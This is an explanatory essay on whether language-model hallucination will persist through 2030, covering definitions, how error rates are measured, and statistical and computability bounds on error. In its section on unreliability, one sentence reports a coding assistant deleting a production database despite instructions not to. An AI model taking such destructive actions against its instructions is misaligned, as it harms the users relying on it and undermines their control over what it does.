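# Will AI hallucination and unreliability persist through 2030?

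## What counts as a hallucination, and what would it mean for hallucination to persist?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most of that text is fluent and much of it is correct, but some is fluent and false. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a state-of-the-art open model at the time, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew the date. In three attempts on 11 May 2025, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

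All three replies had the requested format, and none expressed doubt. Each gave a different date, so at least two had to be wrong, and comparing them showed that the model was guessing. Someone who asked only once could not have noticed this.

### False to the prompt, false to the world

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the company's research, defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements that language models generate. Many researchers also count unsupported statements, such as a claim attributed to a real court ruling that contains nothing of the kind. A definition that covers both is "a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as true." This excludes gibberish, because it is not plausible. It also excludes a short story that the user asked for and a guess that the model marks as a guess, because the model does not present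 either as true.

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. It later came to mean falsehood about the world in general.

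Both senses are still in use, as two kinds of hallucination. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the prompt, including any document the user has supplied. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word was in the question. An *extrinsic* hallucination contradicts the training data or the outside world, as the invented birthdays do. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of each kind. The intrinsic example is a summary that claims the US drug regulator rejected an Ebola vaccine, when the source article reports its approval. The extrinsic example is a confident sentence about the extinction of the "Parisian Tiger", an animal that never existed.

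A reply can be true of the world but contradict the source the model was given. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Whether this is a hallucination depends on whether the task treats the passage or the real world as the authority. Liu and colleagues want every benchmark to state what counts as true, what information the model had access to, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict.

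Outdated answers are harder to classify. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose training data end in September 2023 and which, when asked later about the most recent Summer Olympics, names Tokyo instead of Paris. The paper does not call this a hallucination, because the answer agrees with what the model learned. It separates the two errors because they need different fixes. Abstaining when uncertain prevents invention but adds no knowledge, whereas looking things up adds knowledge. This distinction helps engineers more than users. On 15 September 2026, DeepSeek's chatbot named Keir Starmer as British prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a study of chatbots by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reported the error, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*.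 A reader could not tell from the answer whether it was out of date or made up. Outsiders also rarely know what a model's training data contain, and Bang and colleagues have to assume that Wikipedia is included. The broad definition therefore counts the outdated answer as a hallucination.

Many errors are not hallucinations on any definition. Suppose a user tells an AI agent, a model that takes actions through software, to press "Submit" on a payment page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". If the agent reports pressing Submit, it has hallucinated a button. If it describes the page correctly and then presses Cancel, it has planned badly or ignored its instructions. Liu and colleagues would also separate hallucinations from "incentive errors", in which a model may register its own uncertainty but answers confidently because training rewarded it for doing so. The three dates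 given for Kalai's birthday look like incentive errors. Yet they count as hallucinations under Liu and colleagues' formal definition, which covers any output containing a claim that is false in the chosen reference world. The formal definition is better to work with, because nobody can tell from a date why the model produced it.

### Training, abstention and calibration

A model learns language and most of its facts in pretraining. Developers have it predict each next word in a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. The result is a *base model*, which can continue almost any text plausibly. As OpenAI explains, the training text has no labels for true and false, only examples of fluent language. Spelling and matching brackets follow patterns that recur throughout the text, so mistakes in them disappear as models grow. But a person's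 birthday follows no pattern, and when the text mentions it rarely or never, the model can still supply a date because it has learned what sentences about birthdays look like.

*Post-training* is the later training, often by reinforcement learning, that turns a base model into an assistant. The model produces answers, people or programs score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that post-training reduces some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. It can also reinforce guessing if "I don't know" is scored zero, the same as a wrong answer.

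Declining to answer is *abstention*, and *coverage* is the share of questions that a system answers. A system that abstained on every question would never hallucinate, but it would be useless. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, which presents a test of short factual questions, describes the ideal model as one that answers as many questions as possible correctly, with as few wrong answers as possible. To come near that ideal, a model needs a usable estimate of how likely it is to be right.

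A model is *calibrated* if the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements are true. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. A calibrated forecaster may still know very little. A model that gave each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365 would be calibrated about strangers' birthdays, but if it had to name a date, it would be wrong about 364 times in 365. Calibration reduces false statements only if the model is allowed to abstain and does so when its confidence is low. Post-training can also make calibration worse. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions as a base model and less so after reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI charts that Kalai and colleagues reprint.

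### One phrase, several denominators

Suppose a model gets 45 of 100 questions right, answers 5 wrongly and declines 50. Its *error rate*, the share of all questions that it answers wrongly, is 5%. Of the 50 answers it gave, 5 were wrong, or 10%. Its *conditional hallucination rate*, the share of wrong answers among the questions it either answered wrongly or declined, is 5 out of 55, or about 9%.

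Published tests use the words "hallucination rate" for all three. *HalluScore* (2026) divides by all responses. *KGHaluBench* (2026) subtracts abstentions first for one of its two rates. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 difficult factual questions, report the conditional rate, and so does *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in healthcare assistants. The choice is far from cosmetic. Here is the model from the example beside two other invented ones, each with five wrong answers per hundred questions:

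| Right | Wrong | Declined | Coverage | Error rate | Wrong among answers given | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 50 | 50% | 5% | 10% | 9% |
| 90 | 5 | 5 | 95% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | 90 | 10% | 5% | 50% | 5% |

The model with 90 right answers is the most useful, but it has by far the worst conditional rate because so few questions remain on which it could have abstained. A conditional rate can therefore rise while a model improves. It is also easily misread as the share of all answers that were wrong. Jackson and colleagues give GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. The 81% applies only to the 61% of questions that GPT-5 did not answer correctly, so the model answered about 49% of all questions wrongly.

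Liu and colleagues ask what it means to say that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%". Results from two OpenAI models show that the answer can depend on which responses are counted. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong and declined 1%, while the later gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. The hallucination rate fell by about two thirds as a share of all questions, but by less than a third, from 76% to 54%, as a share of the questions answered. The newer model abstained much more often and was only somewhat more reliable when it did answer.

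Longer texts also make it harder to decide what to count. *SEER* (2025), which has models extract passages that express emotion, counts each extracted span that does not appear in the original text. For an open request such as a biography, Kalai and colleagues count the whole response as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they concede that degrees of error would be more natural. Under that rule, a three-page response has more chances to fail than a one-sentence response. Jackson and colleagues add a category for partly correct answers, which they include in the denominator of their rate but not the numerator. Percentages from different tests are therefore seldom comparable, even when the measures have the same name.

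### Unreliability, the wider problem

A system can also fail its user without stating anything false. *Unreliability* covers every way a system that can do a task fails to do it dependably. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) mention Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions not to. They divide reliability into consistency (the same result when a task is repeated), robustness (performance that holds up when someone rewords the request or a tool breaks), predictability (confidence that tracks success) and safety (limited damage when something goes wrong).

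To measure consistency, the study had 15 models attempt each task five times. If *p* is the share of successful attempts, the task scores (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 for a model that always succeeds or always fails and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. Four successes in five earn only 0.36. Consistency scores were low for all the models. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose a good deal but overall reliability improved only slightly, though calibration, one part of it, improved noticeably. Because the study covers two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, it is better evidence that accuracy can rise without a matching gain in reliability than of how large the gap usually is. Full Fact also found inconsistency in ordinary chatbots when it put 22 questions to five of them every day for ten weeks. The answers were usually right, but TRT Haber reports that several models dated England's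 last major football trophy correctly to 2025 on some days and to 2022 on others.

Small error rates compound over long tasks. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the steps are independent and no errors are corrected, a task of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because real steps are not independent and agents do undo some of their mistakes. Reliability can also fall in long conversations. *ChatGPT уверенно выдумывает факты и забывает инструкции в длинных диалогах*, a Russian news item, reports a test of 18 models in which reliability usually fell as the input grew, though the test used earlier versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude than those now in use.

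### Three meanings of "persist"

In May 2026 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the hallucination paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which states that the problem persists even in state-of-the-art models. Nobody disputes this about current models, but claims about the future are harder to interpret. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) reports that some researchers think hallucinations will never be fully fixed and that others think the problem is overblown. Both could be right, because "hallucination will persist" may mean that errors never reach zero, that they stay frequent enough to matter in use, or that the error rate on a fixed set of questions does not fall.

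Whether errors can reach zero is mostly a question for mathematical proof, because no test could establish it. A model that made no mistakes on 3,000 questions might still, by the usual 95% standard, have a true error rate of one in a thousand. Proofs can show that certain systems must err, and Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error rate of base models. But the conditions of such proofs matter a great deal. The same researchers describe a trivial system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. An error rate above zero may also be tolerable. Rabanser and colleagues note that US aviation regulators work to a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

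Whether errors stay frequent enough to matter depends on the model, how much people use it, how much harm a mistake does and how many mistakes somebody catches. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. The evidence here has to come from practice, and it is hard to interpret. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Mehr Fake-Quellen in Fachartikeln* describes an analysis of half a million scientific papers published between January 2023 and March 2026, which found more than 1,100 references that were probably fabricated, at a rising rate. Over the whole period, that is about one for every 450 papers. The rise shows a growing problem for science, but it could have happened even as models improved, because more researchers used chatbots or fewer of them checked the output.

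To measure whether models make fewer errors over time, researchers must keep the questions, tools and grading the same, which is hard with both new and old benchmarks. Jackson and colleagues used leading models to filter their questions for difficulty, so a poor score on their new test partly reflects how they chose the questions. Old tests overstate reliability once their questions leak into training data, as Bang and colleagues conclude has happened with TruthfulQA, a widely used set of questions about common misconceptions. Progress may also be uneven. *HalluWorld* (2026), which tests models in artificial environments where the truth is known exactly, finds that the best models are close to perfect on information directly in front of them but still make errors when they must remember it or work out what will happen next.

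One of these claims can be true while another is false. Error rates could halve every year on every fixed test and never reach zero. They could also fall while the number of false statements in circulation grows, because people ask more questions and harder ones. Someone who bets on a prediction market that hallucination will be "solved" by some date needs to know which of the three claims the market's wording refers to. Mathematics might settle only the claim about zero in advance.

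## What does the statistical lower bound on error prove?

The best-known proof about hallucination builds on an older problem in statistics, which is to estimate from a sample how likely the next draw is to be something new. *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) traces the usual answer to Alan Turing's work on the Enigma cipher during the Second World War. The statistician I. J. Good published that answer in 1953.

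### Estimating what a sample has missed

Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, with eight common species seen ten times each and 20 other species seen once each. Good and Turing's method estimates the chance that the next sighting will be of a species not yet on the list by dividing the number of species seen exactly once by the number of sightings, which gives 20/100, or 20%. That chance, the total probability of everything absent from the sample, is called the *missing mass*, and the fraction that estimates it is the *singleton rate*. The singleton rate is a share of sightings, not of species, so it is 20% even though 20 of the 28 species (71%) appear only once.

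The method works because the order of the sightings is arbitrary. If a 101st sighting were added to the 100 already made, it would be of a new species exactly when it was a singleton, meaning that its species appeared only once among the 101. The last sighting is no more likely than any other to be a singleton, so the chance that it is of a new species equals the expected share of singletons among all 101. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) gives this as an exact identity. The only approximation is to use the 100 sightings actually made in place of 101.

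In large samples, the singleton rate is a good estimate of the missing mass, whatever the distribution. Under a bound that Kalai and colleagues (2025) quote, the singleton rate in a sample of one million is within about 0.6 percentage points of the missing mass, with 99% probability. But an error of that size could exceed the missing mass if the missing mass is a small fraction of a percent. Accuracy relative to the size of the missing mass depends on how quickly the rare items thin out. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) shows that Good and Turing's estimate has this relative accuracy when there is a long tail of rare items, and that no estimator has it for every distribution. For long-tailed data, *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) finds that the estimate's rate of convergence can hardly be improved. Facts about people, places and events plausibly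 have such a tail, because a few are repeated widely and very many are rarely written down.

### From unseen facts to false statements

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) applied the estimate to language models. They considered arbitrary facts, which follow no rule and so can't be worked out from other facts. Their example is a sentence about who ate what for lunch, where, on which day and why. Birthdays are also arbitrary, but sums are not, because a model that has learned the rules of arithmetic can get a new one right.

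The setting is deliberately easy for the model. The training documents are independent draws from a single source, they contain no errors and at most one such fact each, and the world does not change. Even so, a calibrated model has to produce falsehoods. Calibration in this paper means that statements the model generates with a given probability have, on average, that same probability in real text. The training sample leaves out some facts, and the singleton rate estimates how often those facts come up in real text. A model that put all its probability on memorized facts would give them more than they have in real text, which also contains facts missing from the sample. So a calibrated model must give unseen statements about as much total probability as real text does. Nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods, because the unseen statements include far more falsehoods than truths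 and nothing in the training data separates the two.

In its simplest form, and with 99% probability over the training data, the result is:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

Here *n* is the number of training documents. For lunches, the third term is negligible because the meals that nobody ate vastly outnumber the meals that somebody did. For birthdays, each person has one true date and 364 false ones, so the third term is 300/364, or 82%, and the formula guarantees nothing unless the singleton rate is higher than that. The reasoning still applies to birthdays, but only the later theorem turned it into a useful number.

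Kalai and Vempala also showed that their bound could not be much higher. They described an artificial model that usually repeats memorized facts but picks an unseen statement at random with probability equal to the singleton rate. The model is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than the singleton rate.

The theorem does not explain made-up references to books and articles, which were the most notorious hallucinations when the paper appeared. A real article usually turns up in many places, such as its authors' web pages, publication indexes and other papers' bibliographies, so few references are singletons. Kalai and Vempala concluded that invented references were not statistically necessary and suspected other causes, such as a model's limited capacity to store so many titles. The same reasoning would apply to any court ruling that other documents cite often.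 Some of the most damaging hallucinations may therefore lie outside the bound, and better training or a database could remove them without contradicting the theorem.

### Judging a statement and generating one

Kalai and colleagues reached a more general bound by comparing the task of generating a valid statement with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid, which they call the "Is-It-Valid" problem. In their test for the Is-It-Valid problem, half the statements are valid and drawn from the same source as the training text, and the other half are drawn at random from all plausible falsehoods.

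Any base model can take this test without further training, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Let |*E*| be the number of plausible falsehoods and |*V*| the number of valid statements. The rule is to label a statement "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and "false" otherwise. The share of wrong labels is the misclassification rate, and the theorem is:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

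The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at this one threshold. It is the gap between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of real text above it.

The factor of two arises because falsehoods and real text each make up half of the test. The rule mislabels some falsehoods as valid. Each of these makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. The rule also rejects valid statements to which the model gives too little probability. Say these make up 30% of real text, and hence 15% of the test. If δ is zero, 30% of the model's output must also lie below the threshold. Very little of this output can be valid, since there are at most |*V*| valid statements and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest is false, so the share of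 output that is false is again about double the 15% of the test that is mislabelled.

The bound can be tight, as in the earlier example of a model that has to name a stranger's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That probability is below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date. It misclassifies all the true dates and none of the false ones, for a misclassification rate of one half. Since δ is zero, the theorem gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

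Suppose the model always answers 1 January. It is wrong just as often, but badly miscalibrated. Its δ is 364/365, and the guaranteed minimum error rate drops to roughly zero. A large δ therefore removes the guarantee that the model errs, without making the model truthful. If the training text always gave a date, a model that answered "I don't know" about every stranger would also have a large δ, and it would make no errors.

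The theorem applies to any model design, whether or not the model generates text one word at a time. It also covers errors that don't come from missing facts, because anything that makes valid and false statements hard to tell apart raises the misclassification rate. One such cause is a model that is too simple for the task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", such a model predicts the next word from "out of" alone. It cannot distinguish whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, so its error rate is at least one half, however much text it trains on. Counting letters is a more recent example. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, as described earlier, but DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before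 answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly.

A better model can remove these errors entirely, as R1 did, but no model can recall a stranger's birthday that was never in its training data.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The bound is informative only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining makes δ small. Pretraining minimizes *cross-entropy*, a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually occurred. The penalty shrinks as that probability rises.

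Suppose 70% of a model's output lies above the threshold, compared with 60% of real text, so that δ is 0.10. One crude way to adjust the model is to multiply the probability of every statement above the threshold by a factor *s* and then rescale all the probabilities to sum to one. At *s* = 1, the cross-entropy changes with *s* at a rate of exactly 0.70 − 0.60, so a factor slightly below one would reduce it. If the percentages were reversed, a factor slightly above one would reduce it. This adjustment brings no gain only when the two shares are equal, in which case δ is zero. Training that can make such a simple adjustment, and that runs until no small change helps, should therefore end with δ close to zero.

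This is easy to achieve, since even a model that knew nothing and gave every statement the same probability would have a δ of zero. The theorem is stronger for needing much less than full calibration. But the argument assumes that training gets close to a point where no small change helps, and it does not establish how close real training comes. Anyone with access to a model's probabilities and a sample of its training text could measure δ by comparing how much of the model's output and how much of the training text lie above the threshold. The evidence from a real system is the GPT-4 chart mentioned earlier, which covers multiple-choice questions and so measures something related to δ but not δ itself.

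The theorem applies to base models, and its bound does not constrain the abstaining database described earlier. Post-training optimizes for goals other than cross-entropy, so it need not keep δ small. In a talk presenting the result of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero, though current tests reward guessing.

### The bound in numbers

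For arbitrary facts the misclassification rate has a simple estimate, and this yields the theorem that people usually have in mind when they say that hallucination is mathematically unavoidable. Each prompt, such as a request for one person's birthday, has a single correct answer, chosen at random and unrelated to the answers to other prompts. The training text contains *N* examples, and in some of them the response may be "I don't know", which counts as valid. The singleton rate, *sr*, is the number of prompts that receive an actual answer exactly once, divided by *N*. With probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model for which:

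error rate ≥ *sr* − 2/min|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here min|*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any prompt. Kalai and colleagues also give a method, with δ equal to zero, whose error rate has an upper bound close to this lower bound. The method memorizes every answer in the training text, abstains as often as the text does, and otherwise picks an answer at random. With 99% probability, its error rate is at most *sr* − *sr*/(max|*E*| + 1) + 13/√*N*, where max|*E*| is the largest number of wrong answers for any prompt.

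Take a singleton rate of 20% and birthdays with 364 wrong dates each. The term 2/364 is about half a percentage point, a great improvement on the 82 points of the 2024 formula. The term with *N* is more troublesome:

| Training examples (*N*) | Error rate is at least (less δ) | Memorizing method errs at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | no guarantee | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
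| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

With 100 million examples, the two formulas put the lowest achievable error rate of a calibrated model between 18% and about 20%. With one million, the guaranteed minimum is only 7.7%, and below roughly 330,000 it vanishes. The minimum falls because the formula subtracts an allowance for chance and for slack in the proof, which is larger for smaller samples, not because models make fewer errors with less data. This matters when someone applies the theorem to one kind of fact, because *N* then counts only the examples of that kind. A corpus of trillions of words may hold hundreds of millions of statements about birthdays but only a few thousand about the opening hours of village libraries, so the theorem would guarantee no minimum error rate for questions about those hours.

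Informal summaries of the theorem can mislead in two ways. Kalai and colleagues write that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. In the theorem, the 20% is a share of training examples, just as the birdwatcher's 20% was a share of sightings. The error rate also applies to prompts that arrive in the same proportions as in the training text, where famous people appear often. Users would see more errors than that if they asked mostly about obscure people, and fewer if they asked about celebrities.

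The number of singletons matters only because it estimates how many other facts the training text left out. The model need not get the singletons themselves wrong, since the memorizing method answers all of them correctly. A real model may well fail to retain a fact that appeared only once in training, and such errors come on top of the minimum. The theorem also assumes that the training text is free of mistakes, and any mistakes would raise the error rate further.

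### A controlled test

The singletons in a commercial model's training data are hard to count, so Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, built data sets with controlled singleton rates. In their first experiment, each fact was a row from the film database IMDb, listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often facts were repeated, drew 10,000 rows at a time, and trained very simple models that predict each item from the one before it. Such a model can wrongly attach the cast of one film to the director of another.

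As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a roughly straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The direction agrees with the theory, and the slope of about one half does not contradict it, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns caution that the exact coefficients varied a good deal with the type and size of the model and with the data. The singleton rate therefore predicted well which data sets would produce more hallucination, but predicted the percentage poorly.

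They then deliberately miscalibrated the model by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, while leaving the singleton rate unchanged. In some cases this halved the hallucination rate. The model became overconfident about the chosen facts and produced them more often, so less of its output consisted of uncertain combinations. When they gave the extra weight to the whole corpus, the effect disappeared because the relative frequencies returned to their original values.

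A second experiment used small neural language models and 10,000 synthetic biographies. In the smallest model, T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy when asked for a particular fact stayed about level, whereas ordinary training would have kept improving it slowly. In two GPT-2 models, the same late repetition increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it, by 8–10%. GPT-2 is much closer in design to current chatbots than T5 is, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to how well the technique would work on them. The experiments support the theorem's central claim, that calibration and the singleton rate together govern this kind of error. They also show that one way of reducing the error leaves a model that keeps producing the same few facts. They don't settle whether suppressing invention must always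 narrow what a model can produce.

### What more data would do

If unseen facts set the minimum, a larger training set should lower it, at a rate that depends on how common the rare facts are. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, calculated this rate for what he calls a toy model, a program that stores every example it sees and fails only on items it has not seen, so its expected error rate equals the expected missing mass. With a fixed number of equally common items, the error rate would fall exponentially as the data grew. Real data often follow a power law instead, in which the frequency of the *i*-th most common item is proportional to 1/*i*^*a* for some exponent *a* greater than 1. With *a* = 1.5, for example, the hundredth most common item is a thousandth as frequent as the first. The missing mass then shrinks in proportion to *N*^−(1 − 1/*a*), which is Hutter's result rewritten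 in terms of *a*.

The table applies this formula to three exponents. It is illustrative arithmetic, since the exponents are not measurements from any body of facts.

| Exponent *a* | Missing mass left after 10 times the data | After 100 times the data | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 32% | 10% | 4 times |
| 1.5 | 46% | 22% | 8 times |
| 1.2 | 68% | 46% | 64 times |

A minimum of 20% would thus fall to about 9% with ten times the data if *a* were 1.5, but only to about 14% if *a* were 1.2. Each further halving requires multiplying the data by the same factor, and if the supply of facts is endless, the missing mass never reaches zero. On these assumptions, collecting more text is a slow way to make a model reliable about obscure facts, and it is slower when the tail is longer.

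Kalai and Vempala note that in power-law data a constant fraction of items often appears exactly once, however large the data set becomes. The minimum error rate can still fall, because that fraction is a share of *distinct* items, like the birdwatcher's 71%. Ben-Hamou and colleagues give its limit as 1/*a*, which is 67% for *a* = 1.5 and 83% for *a* = 1.2. So most of the different facts in a huge corpus may still appear only once, while questions about facts outside it become steadily rarer. As the corpus grows, the errors involve more and more obscure facts, so a user with an unusual question may notice little change even as the average error rate falls.

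"Ten times the data" here means ten times as many new, independent examples from the same source. Copies of old pages do not count. They would lower the measured singleton rate, because a fact that appears twice is no longer a singleton, but they would teach the model nothing new. The theorems also assume a fixed set of facts, but births, appointments and council meetings add arbitrary facts every day, and a model's training data contain none that arise after the cutoff date.

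Accuracy can improve much faster on knowledge that follows rules. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's isolated items with artificial data generated by a hierarchy of hidden rules. On the rule-based data, the error rate stays high until there are enough examples to reveal the rules, then drops steeply, because a learned rule also covers examples that were not in the training data. Grammar and arithmetic resemble the rule-based data, whereas a stranger's birthday is an isolated item. A model trained on more text may therefore stop making reasoning mistakes long before it stops inventing dates, unless it looks the dates up or declines to answer.

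## Is some error unavoidable for every AI system?

The statistical lower bound concerns base models, but people often cite it as proof that AI will always hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues disagree, arguing that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is the program mentioned earlier, which answers from a question database and a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". It never states a falsehood as long as its entries are correct.

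### The price of never being wrong

Such a program avoids errors but is miscalibrated. Suppose a similar database holds every birthday in a training text that always gives a date, and that 20% of new birthday questions from the same source concern people the text never mentioned. The database abstains on that 20% and gives every reply with certainty, so all its output lies above the theorem's probability threshold, compared with 80% of real text. The miscalibration term δ is therefore 20 percentage points, which cancels the minimum error rate of about 20% that the theorem would otherwise guarantee.

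This kind of miscalibration does users little harm. It measures how far the program's output departs from the training text, in which people state dates and seldom write that they don't know them. The database is well calibrated in the weather forecaster's sense, because every date it gives with certainty is right. But users get no answer to one birthday question in five, and the original program, which handles only sums and a fixed list of questions, would decline nearly everything people ask a chatbot.

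Kalai and colleagues note that even a base model would make no errors if its output exactly matched the true distribution of text, but that it would need a prohibitive amount of training data. The counterexample therefore proves that a system without hallucinations is possible, but not that a general assistant can avoid them and stay useful. Whether it can depends on how well training can teach a model to abstain only when it should.

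### An argument from computability

A separate argument is meant to cover every language model, whatever its design, training data or prompts. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines a formal world in which each prompt has exactly one correct output. A model hallucinates in this world if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one prompt wrong. The proof that hallucination is inevitable uses diagonalization, a technique Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

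The construction starts by numbering all possible prompts. It then numbers the models, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model, and enters every model's answer to every prompt in a table. Here is the corner of such a table, with invented answers:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **7** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 4 | **2** | 9 | 4 |
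| Model 3 | 7 | 6 | **5** | 8 |
| Model 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | **3** |
| Truth A | 8 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Truth B | 8 | 4 | 10 | 9 |

Truth A adds one to each answer on the diagonal, so model 1 is wrong on prompt 1, model 2 is wrong on prompt 2, and so on. This guarantees only one error per model, and model 1 still gets prompt 2 right. Truth B guarantees more errors. Its answer to prompt n is one more than the largest answer that models 1 to n give to that prompt. Model 1 is therefore wrong on every prompt, model 2 on every prompt from the second onwards, and model 100 on every prompt from the hundredth onwards, so every model fails on infinitely many prompts. A computer could calculate either truth by following these rules, so the failures do not depend on the truth being uncomputable.

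The argument's weakness is that it defines the truth by choosing answers the models did not give. This shows that for every model there is some conceivable truth that it gets wrong. It does not show that the actual facts about birthdays or court rulings form such a truth. Xu and colleagues argue that the result applies to real models because the formal world is part of the real one, but this only follows for a model that people expect to learn any computable function. Their own summary of the practical implications is narrower than their title, since it covers models that learn only from input-output pairs and that people use as general problem solvers.

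They also concede that the theorem for individual models does not apply to a model that gets information about the truth in some other way, such as from a database, a search engine or a calculator, though they say how far such aids can scale is an open problem. They accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but reply that once a model answers a question outside its training data, one can construct a world in which that answer is wrong. By that standard a calculator is unreliable too, because one can define a truth in which 3 + 8 is not 11.

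The theorem implies that asking a model to check its own work, or combining several models, cannot guarantee correct answers on every conceivable task. The resulting system is itself a computable model, so it has its own row in the table.

### Failing somewhere and failing often

A model can be wrong on infinitely many prompts and still almost never be wrong in use. Suppose half of all questions are prompt 1, a quarter are prompt 2, an eighth are prompt 3, and so on. A model that fails on prompt 21 and every later prompt has infinitely many failures, but its users encounter one only about once in a million questions. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) use a similar example in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* to explain how two seemingly opposed theorems can both hold. They strengthen the negative result by constructing a single set of correct answers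 that every computable model gets wrong on infinitely many prompts. They also prove that, whatever the correct answers are and whichever prompts people tend to ask, a suitable training method can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as one likes.

Their positive theorem has demanding assumptions. The training prompts must be independent draws from the same distribution as users' later prompts. The answers in the training data must be acceptable, and what counts as acceptable must not change. There must also be enough training data, and knowing in advance how much is enough requires some information about how long users' prompts tend to be.

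The proof uses a "rote memorizer", which stores each training prompt with its answer and returns a blank for any other prompt. It succeeds once the training data contain nearly everything that anyone will ask, which takes an enormous amount of data because the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length. With only 26 letters and a space, there are about 2 × 10²⁴ strings of 17 characters, the length of the question "What is language?" Suzuki and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about language, the data required by any method grow exponentially in the worst case. They think real models need less, because language has structure that a model can exploit, but they do not calculate how much less or claim that anyone could assemble the data. They conclude only that when hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument.

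The rote memorizer closely resembles the database that abstains. Suzuki and colleagues count a blank as a hallucination unless a blank is an acceptable answer. If they counted it as an abstention, the memorizer would state no falsehoods, however little correct training data it had, and more data would only raise its coverage. Its probability of failure is at most the missing mass, which shrinks slowly when the data have a long tail of rare items. So the theorem removes one reason to think hallucination is permanent, but it gives no reason to expect much progress by 2030.

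### Undecidable questions and a million facts

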